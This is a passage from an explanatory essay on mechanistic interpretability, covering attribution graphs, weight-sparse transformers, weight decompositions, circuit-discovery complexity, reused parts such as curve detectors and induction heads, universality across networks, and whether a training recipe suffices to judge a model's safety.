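Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but a replacement that disagrees this often is still a poor guide to the original.

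Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, though possibly by a different mechanism.

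With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

a_s is the strength of the earlier feature, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from it to the later one. A feature of strength 2 with a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2, and the later feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions. In the resulting *attribution graph*, the nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs, and the edges are the contributions.

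Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. That often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features to make the diagram readable.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their own first letter, and these activate features for "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that starts with N. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, and the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

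Researchers check a graph by changing the strength of a feature in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output respond as predicted. The effects are generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. One extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), adds an explanation of the attention patterns.

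An attribution graph is a fairly short account of one answer, but it depends on a very large transcoder. In the 18-layer model, each feature needs one list of numbers to read from the residual stream and an average of nine to write to it. If the model were 1,000 activations wide, its layers would hold roughly 200 million weights and the transcoder about 100 billion. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest a way to avoid needing a transcoder in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly.

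Graphs for separate prompts also don't easily combine into a description of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the connections between features without reference to any prompt, but many of these connections are interference caused by superposition. They could still use this method to work out how the model adds small numbers.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. Each unit can therefore read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

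The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still perform well with everything else fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of non-zero weights. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on Python code.

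The search tests whether a circuit is sufficient for its task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed the circuit and left everything else intact, and performance dropped severely. A circuit shown only to be sufficient might be a backup that the model rarely uses.

The circuit for closing strings has nine weights. In the first MLP layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. A programmer could write this procedure by hand, so for this one small behaviour it meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard.

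A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, and predicting the failure is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

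These were some of the simplest circuits, and each still took a researcher about a day of work. The parts of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that the circuit uses. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some smaller contributors that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

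The models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. The researchers don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording suspected.

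They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

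*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computation. This is a risk whenever an algorithm searches for a small part of a model that can do a task, because that part may work differently on its own than it does within the whole model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding the other parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

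Studying one task at a time also gives an incomplete picture of a weight that takes part in several circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether single weights have short descriptions that hold across all the text a model was trained on. They removed one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify such tokens. One function picks out the words "import" and "from".

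To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 100 units, and restoring it only where the function applies lowers the loss by 90, the function's *recovery* is 90%. They then restored the weight only in all the other places, which should undo very little of the increase. A function passed if recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and the function applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes functions that succeed by applying almost everywhere.

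| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description. Some may need a richer description, since nearly all the functions used only one to three neighbouring tokens. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

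A function that correctly predicts when a weight matters still doesn't describe what the weight computes. For example, one unit that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This description is more specific than "detects numbers", but it doesn't explain what the model does with the unit's output.

### Dividing up an ordinary model's weights

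Bushnaq and colleagues looked for simple parts in an existing dense model without training a sparse one. They split each table of weights W into a sum of *rank-one* tables, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over subcomponents c

Each entry of a rank-one table is the product of one number from a column u and one from a row v. For example, the column (2, 3) and the row (1, 4) give a table with rows (2, 8) and (3, 12). A rank-one table with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries but takes only 1,536 numbers to specify. Its output depends on only one direction in the input and always lies along one direction. The method can write a weight table as a sum of more rank-one subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, which lets it separate mechanisms that share the same activations.

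The method is meant to find subcomponents of which only a few matter for any one token. A second network estimates the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. To test the estimates, the researchers multiply every subcomponent by a number between its g and 1 and compare the new output with the original. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

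| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the multipliers are random numbers from the allowed ranges |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search chooses the most damaging allowed multipliers |
| Importance minimality | High total importance, Σ gᵖ, for each token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important for many tokens |
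| Delta | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

The reconstruction losses require that unimportant subcomponents can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination. Without this requirement, the method could produce a lookup table. It could create a separate subcomponent for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, and mark only that subcomponent as important for that text. The reconstruction would be perfect with all the others removed, but the subcomponents would have nothing to do with how the model works. Random multipliers reveal this by switching some of the others partly on, which makes the reconstruction inaccurate.

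The frequency term favors separating unrelated mechanisms. Two such mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one table, and the importance term does not favor splitting them. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 for n tokens in a batch and 0 for the rest, its frequency penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent important for 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970 units, while two that are each important for a different 500 have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty.

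Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. They decomposed the 28 million weights in those layers but left out the table that represents the vocabulary. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 had more than negligible average importance. On average, only 205 were important for any given token.

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to line breaks. In one test, the texts that activate each subcomponent had about as much in common as those that activate a standard transcoder feature. Making the decomposition eight times as large left the number of subcomponents in regular use at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the transcoder. This is good evidence that the method avoids the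 splitting described earlier.

The method also handles attention well. An attention layer has several heads, which can share a computation. According to Gao and colleagues, this sharing usually prevents Kamath's extension of attribution graphs from producing simple attention circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the two subcomponents greatly reduced that attention.

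They then traced how the model closes an angle bracket in the text "< u, v >". Their pruned graph has 14 subcomponents. The full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and removing two of the subcomponents reduces it to 0.046. They call this account very incomplete because the full graph is far more intricate.

They also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect with less disruption elsewhere. They had chosen this task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle emoticons and nothing else, so the task isn't typical.

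### How much shorter the description is

A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 attention table takes 1,536 numbers, and a piece of an MLP table, which measures 768 by 3,072, takes 3,840. The total therefore depends on which tables the subcomponents come from:

| What the description covers | Subcomponents | Numbers | Share of the 28 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole decomposition | 9,972 live | 15 to 38 million | 54% to 135% |
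| One token, on average | 205 important | 0.3 to 0.8 million | 1% to 3% |

The decomposition as a whole isn't clearly shorter than the weights. It does shrink the second of the four layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues give the number of live subcomponents for each attention weight matrix. That layer's 848 live subcomponents (386 in attention and 462 in the MLP) take 2.4 million numbers, compared with 7.1 million weights. But the first and last layers each have about four times as many live subcomponents.

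The description of a single token is much shorter. Given all the subcomponents, stating which 205 of the 9,972 are important takes only about 1,440 bits. As with sparse features, this short description depends on a long list of parts that covers all inputs, but here the list is about as long as the layers it describes instead of many times longer.

The short account is also less accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with different subcomponents switched on, and compared it with the loss at earlier points in the original model's training. The losses are in natural-logarithm units:

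| What is switched on | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The account with 205 subcomponents per token corresponds to the fourth row, so it predicts text only as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The dictionary for GPT-4 recovered about 10%, but it replaced the activations of just one layer, while this method replaces the weights of all four layers. Comparing such figures between models is risky because they depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

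The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging multipliers runs for longer. After 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output and the original model's is 0.83. The divergence rises to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the outputs after the longer searches are much worse than guessing, and the subcomponents marked as unimportant can matter a great deal in some combinations.

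This weakens the case for combining accounts of separate inputs into one account of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one text and another set explains a second, keeping both sets preserves both answers only if the subcomponents that are unimportant for a text don't interfere with it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to the search is necessary, or even desirable, because a thorough search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice, but they can't say how much resistance is enough.

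They also caution that a short list of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. A few subcomponents can feed thousands of MLP units, whose nonlinear functions may combine the inputs in complicated ways. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone. Early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they might have been.

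Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to shorten the connections instead. They approximate each table of weights as the product of two tables of mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from a few places and writes to a few others. At the same accuracy, their circuits typically needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to pass tests of sufficiency and necessity, and fitting the tables took less than 1% as much data. When they used Bushnaq and colleagues' original method to replace single tables in other language models, it wasn't accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to modify it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original would do after careful tuning for those models.

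Which method looks best can depend on whether one counts subcomponents, connections or numbers, so a common measure would help. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes the length of a two-part code, in which the first part is the explanation and the second corrects its mistakes. The explanation must also be *compositional*, meaning that accounts of the parts, combined in the way the parts connect, give an account of the whole. Each account must be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does, to within a chosen error. This rules out labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part.

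The paper proposes finding such explanations through *compressive refinement*, which rearranges a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes. For example, a model that recognises ten animals and six colours needs 60 cases if it treats every combination separately, but only 16 if it has separate mechanisms for animals and colours. The length of an explanation in human terms depends on the reader, so the theory measures the model's structure as a proxy. The paper proves that compressing the structure also shortens the explanation, but only under a condition it calls the parsimony criterion.

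### Whether short circuits can be found

A good measure of an explanation's length doesn't provide a practical way to find the shortest one. In a network with just 100 units, about 10³⁰ sets of units could form a circuit. Testing a billion sets a second would take 40 trillion years. A cleverer method might avoid testing them all, but there is mathematical evidence that no method can always find the shortest explanation efficiently.

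Ramaswamy's theorem, described earlier, concerned experiments on animals. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the same kind of problem for artificial networks, where researchers can read every weight. They prove that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the same worst-case sense, though some more modest questions about circuits can be solved efficiently. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that the difficulty remains even for a researcher who faces no other obstacles, and proved that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove it.

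*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on neuroscience and machine learning, treats such results as "insurmountable" barriers to reducing a network to circuits. It also warns of *localization illusions*, in which an experiment wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example, in which researchers found the layers where a language model seemed to hold certain facts but couldn't tell from this where to edit the model to change them.

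The theorems don't justify the word "insurmountable", because they concern the worst case and trained networks may be much easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet programs have solved real examples with tens of thousands of cities. An explanation also seldom requires the smallest possible circuit. Gao and colleagues' search often left in a few unnecessary parts, which they removed by hand, but the circuits were still small enough to understand.

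This reply needs evidence that the networks people care about are easier. The weight-sparse models show that training can produce networks whose circuits are easy to find, but those models were trained for that purpose. In dense models of similar ability, the same search found much larger circuits, and nobody knows whether it missed smaller ones. Bushnaq and colleagues run into the difficulty when they test whether unimportant subcomponents can be switched off in any combination. An average token has 9,767 unimportant subcomponents, which gives 2^9,767 combinations. That is too many to test, so the researchers can only search for harmful ones, and longer searches find worse ones.

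Guarantees may be possible for narrower questions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Vilas and colleagues suggest choosing the level of detail more carefully, since it may be infeasible to describe a large model neuron by neuron but feasible to describe its larger parts. They point out that theories of how people divide speech into segments suggested to neuroscientists what to look for, and that they then made progress on speech by studying rhythms across groups of neurons.

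## Parts reused within and across networks

Bushnaq and colleagues' list of nearly 10,000 live subcomponents takes about as many numbers to write down as the weights it describes. The list would be much shorter if many of the subcomponents were variations on a few designs. If other networks contained the same designs, each design could be described once for all of the networks.

### What reuse saves

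Suppose a part takes P bits to describe and a network contains n near-copies of it. Describing every copy in full takes nP bits. The alternative is to define the part once, then give each copy a pointer of r bits, which identifies the definition and the copy's place in the network, and c bits of corrections for whatever differs. The total is then

P + n(r + c)

If a part of P = 10,000 bits appears n = 10 times, and each copy needs a pointer of r = 20 bits and a correction of c = 500 bits, the description takes 15,200 bits instead of 100,000. With corrections of 9,500 bits it takes 105,200, which is longer than ten full descriptions. Reuse saves space only if r + c is less than P(n − 1)/n, or 9,000 bits here. Showing that reuse shortens a description therefore requires measuring the corrections as well as finding parts that look alike.

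### Curve detectors

The best-studied family of near-copies is in InceptionV1, the older image classifier mentioned earlier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of ten neurons in one of the network's early layers that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When the researchers gradually rotated a picture that activated one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew.

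The weights have the same symmetry. Each curve detector gets its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer below, each connected to it by a 5-by-5 grid of weights. If the simpler detector has a similar orientation, its positive weights lie along the curve, so the curve detector in effect responds to a short piece of curve at every point. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. If ten detectors each get input from ten simpler ones, their connections have 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights. If the symmetry were exact, the 250 weights of one detector and ten angles would be enough to describe them all.

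Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this kind of symmetry *equivariance* and define it as

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the picture, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation by 36 degrees. Rotating the picture has the same effect as moving the activations one place along the list. InceptionV1 also has families of neurons for the same pattern at different sizes, in different colours or in mirror image. The researchers compare this to a computer program with the same function pasted in many places, since a reader has to understand the function only once.

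Part of this saving comes from the architecture specified in the training recipe. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so each feature needs only one neuron, whereas a brain would need tens of thousands of copies. InceptionV1's architecture requires this reuse across positions, but the reuse across orientations developed in training.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They prove that if a network's end-to-end function is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning roughly that the function determines them apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units. A photograph classifier has only some of these symmetries, because a mirrored photograph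 of a dog looks ordinary but an upside-down dog is rare. This may be why Olah and colleagues found rotated copies mostly in the early layers and mirror-image pairs in the middle ones.

The copies aren't exact, and someone has to find the families by going through the neurons. The family of curve detectors also has gaps. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report orientations to which none of the ten neurons responds well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found features for several of the missing orientations. At least some of the irregularity therefore came from describing the layer neuron by neuron, and describing it with autoencoder features required fewer corrections. Gorton presents the findings as an early report based on examples, not a systematic survey.

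In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they understood the design of curve detectors by building some with every weight set by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the learned ones, over a range of sizes and orientations. For this one part of a network, the researchers met Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a description that lets a programmer build it without training.

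Olah and colleagues also correctly predicted what kinds of part a different network would contain. They trained a classifier whose architecture forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Nobody had tuned it, so it classified pictures very badly, but it developed families of detectors for curves, boundaries and fur much like those in InceptionV1.

### Induction heads

The equivalent example in language models is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarise its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works in four steps:

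1. The current token is A.
2. The head searches the earlier text for another A.
3. It attends to the token that came straight after that A, which is B.
4. It raises the probability that B comes next.

If a story has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and the current word is "Professor", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion such pairs, and one short rule covers all of them, including pairs that never occurred in training. The head finds the answer in the text, so it doesn't need to store which token follows which. This supports the distinction drawn earlier between a network's facts and its way of using them.

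According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Olsson and colleagues also suspected induction heads can match more abstract patterns. A complete description of how a model uses them would be longer than the four steps. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* points out that models have more than one induction head, and that researchers know little about why or how the heads depend on one another.

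### One circuit for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a model reuses whole circuits, not just single components such as induction heads. They argue that if every task had its own circuit, explaining the circuits one by one would leave researchers no better off than having the full model.

One study compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the *indirect-object* task, a text mentions Matthew and Robert, then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should answer "Matthew". In the *coloured-objects* task, the text lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

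To find the circuits, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts with different answers. They replaced one head's output in one run with its output from the other, and let the change reach only certain later heads or the final prediction. They started with the heads that most affected the prediction and worked backwards. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with *mover heads*, which copy a word from the text into the answer. In between, the circuit for names uses *inhibition heads* to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, leaving the other name, while the circuit for colours uses *content gatherer heads* to steer them towards the object in the question.

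Two further tasks, used for comparison, were to complete a range of years with an end date later than the start and to name a country's capital.

| Tasks compared | Parts in common |
|---|---|
| Indirect object and coloured objects | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Range of years and coloured objects | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Range of years and indirect object | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Capitals and both main tasks | 4 of 16 (25%) |

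The 32 heads are all those in either of the main circuits. Separate descriptions would have to cover 29 heads for the names task and 28 for the coloured-objects task, or 57 in total, so sharing reduces the number of heads to explain by 44%. But this pair of tasks isn't typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task after noticing that it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for the names task.

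The capitals task shares four of its seven mover heads with the other two tasks. The rest of its circuit relies heavily on MLP layers, which build up information about the country before the mover heads copy out the answer. The tasks share a method of copying, but the model still has to store facts such as the capital of France.

GPT-2 Medium gets the name right every time but the colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active in the colour task but spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike. When they forced these three heads, and a fourth that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to supply the wrong answers themselves, so this didn't make the model better at the task. Because the fourth head lowers the score of those answers directly,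 changing the inhibition heads alone provides better evidence of reuse. That change raised accuracy to 81.5%, largely by turning the mover heads away from the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

In larger models, the tasks share fewer individual heads. Of the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task, the tasks had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of these heads were still mover heads in both models. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so the tasks may use different copies of one design. By the formula above, reusing a design still shortens the description if the copies are similar enough. But Merullo and colleagues' analysis of the larger models was preliminary, and they didn't measure how much the copies differ.

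Later studies also find partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using a task written in symbols, then tested them on a version in ordinary language. The heads still affected the answers, but both versions required a yes or no, so the shared part may produce the answer rather than do the reasoning. The paper cites another study in which the indirect-object circuit carried over to reworded prompts with some additional connections, and it warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. For image classifiers, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories share from less than 1% to more than 99% of their parts.

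### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which is called the *universality hypothesis*. If it holds strongly enough, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and look up the parts of each new network. The team had found curve detectors and *high-low frequency detectors* in four image classifiers with different architectures, though they called this evidence anecdotal. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

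Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four things that two networks might share: their outputs, the steps of their computation, the information in their activations, and their individual components. Networks can match in one of these and differ in another, as the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms showed for modular addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, compared the steps of computation. They trained small networks to combine operations, such as two successive shuffles of five objects, into the single operation with the same effect. Mathematicians can assign each operation a a square table of numbers, ρ(a), such that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined operation. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks use such tables:

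1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the table's diagonal.

The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the tables are rotations and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock formula. The researchers found this method for seven sets of operations, in two architectures, with four seeds each. The exact mechanism is in dispute, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* tried to reconcile this explanation with another that contradicts it.

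Which tables a network used varied with the seed. Shuffles of five objects have six useful kinds of table, and a network can use any combination of them. Over 50 seeds, most networks used two. The usual choices were a single number, which records only whether the shuffle is even or odd, and one of the kinds with four rows and columns. Some networks used larger tables, and the size of a table didn't reliably predict whether a network would learn it. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the networks show *weak universality*, meaning that they share principles, but not *strong universality*, meaning that they share the same features and circuits.

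Weak universality shortens a description nearly as much as strong universality does. Once a reader knows the general method, stating which of the six kinds of table a network uses takes at most six bits. But nobody could work out those bits from the training recipe, because the networks differed only in their random seeds.

### Neurons and representations in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They compared this correlation with a baseline, the best correlation they could get from random mixtures of neurons, and counted a neuron as universal if it exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average across the other models. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253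 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The universal neurons usually had clear roles. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and another makes years less likely as the next token. The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the threshold used. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.3% of neurons in GPT-2 Small at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. At 0.5, the share rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at the next.

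Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others, about 94% of the total, changed them very little. This result needs confirmation, because engineers can usually remove only half of a model's weights.

Matching single neurons is a strict test because, with superposition, two networks could represent the same features with different mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which networks learned the same small set of dimensions but divided it up differently. In other studies they cite, researchers joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, with a linear translation between them, and lost little performance. Gurnee and colleagues also cite studies that found very low similarity. Such comparisons can also overstate similarity. Olah and colleagues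 point out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would have highly correlated activations without being the same part.

Larger structures seem to recur more reliably. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the parts of a small language model respond to different kinds of token. The maps had a very similar overall shape for all four seeds, but a group of tokens separated from the main body during training in only two of them.

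Sun and Toneva applied their measure of shared method, which runs from 0 to 1, to the indirect-object task in models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the families. They suggest that researchers could study Pythia's 160-million-weight model on this task instead of its 2.8-billion-weight model. But an account of how Pythia identifies the indirect object apparently wouldn't carry over to GPT-2, although both families are transformers that learned to predict text.

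### A regular head and a long tail

Curve detectors and induction heads may be well understood because they are unusually regular. Researchers are more likely to notice a part if it recurs, and more likely to publish an account of it if the account is short. Even curve detectors have what Olah and colleagues call a "long tail of smaller connections" to other features, and the researchers don't understand what many of these connections do.

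Cataloguing the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would still leave 97,051 of the model's 98,304 neurons to describe individually. Gerasimov and colleagues' division between stable and unstable features is similar, and both cases resemble the heavy tail of rules that Lillicrap and Kording described in Go.

Having many parts doesn't necessarily make the tail important. The unstable features, for example, mattered much less than the stable ones. But parts that hardly affect the average loss may still matter in unusual cases.

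Better methods may also eliminate some of the tail. Gorton's features filled gaps among the curve-detecting neurons, and the networks that multiply modulo a prime looked irregular until researchers put the numbers in the right order. The share of parts without a known counterpart is therefore only an upper limit on the share that is idiosyncratic, and nobody has a good estimate of how far below it the true share lies.

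### What recurring parts imply about training

Recurring parts help both sides of the argument about where to look for understanding. They make each explanation more valuable to those who study trained networks, because the formula for reuse applies across networks as well as within one. An explanation of a curve detector is useful again in every classifier that contains one.

For those who prefer to study training, a part that appears with every seed must be caused by something the training runs have in common, not by a particular set of starting weights. Olah and colleagues found some of the same low-level features in several architectures and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, which suggests that these features come from the nature of photographs and the task of classifying them. Induction heads appear in large language models at around the same time as a sudden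 change in the loss, according to *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*. Lillicrap and Kording would expect explanations based on training to be the compact ones.

An explanation of why a part forms usually comes after someone has found it. Olah and colleagues hadn't anticipated high-low frequency detectors, which made sense to them only after they had examined the neurons. The many repeated phrases in text are a reason to expect some mechanism for copying them, but they don't specify the four steps of an induction head. It works best to combine explaining why parts form with examining trained networks, as when Olah and colleagues used what they had learned from one trained network to predict which features a new architecture would produce.

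Neither a catalogue of reused parts nor the training recipe compactly describes the parts that differ from seed to seed. The catalogue has no entry for them, and the recipe doesn't determine which of them a given network will have.

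## Whether the recipe is enough to judge a model's safety

Before releasing a language model, a developer needs to know how it will behave on requests that nobody has tried. In principle, the complete training specification determines this behaviour, but the only known way to find out exactly what it will be is to train the model and run it. In practice, the recipe is enough to judge safety only if someone who knows the objective, method and data can predict the model's behaviour in untested cases well enough.

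### The case for judging by training

Developers can often trace a fault to its origin in training. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) attributes this to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. This explanation fits in one sentence, covers all the languages involved and shows developers what to fix. A description of how the weights produced the Russian words would be far longer and might not show how to fix the fault.

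However, the researchers didn't find the cause by reading through the training data. A tool that describes a model's activations in words showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages, which suggested what kind of training example to look for.

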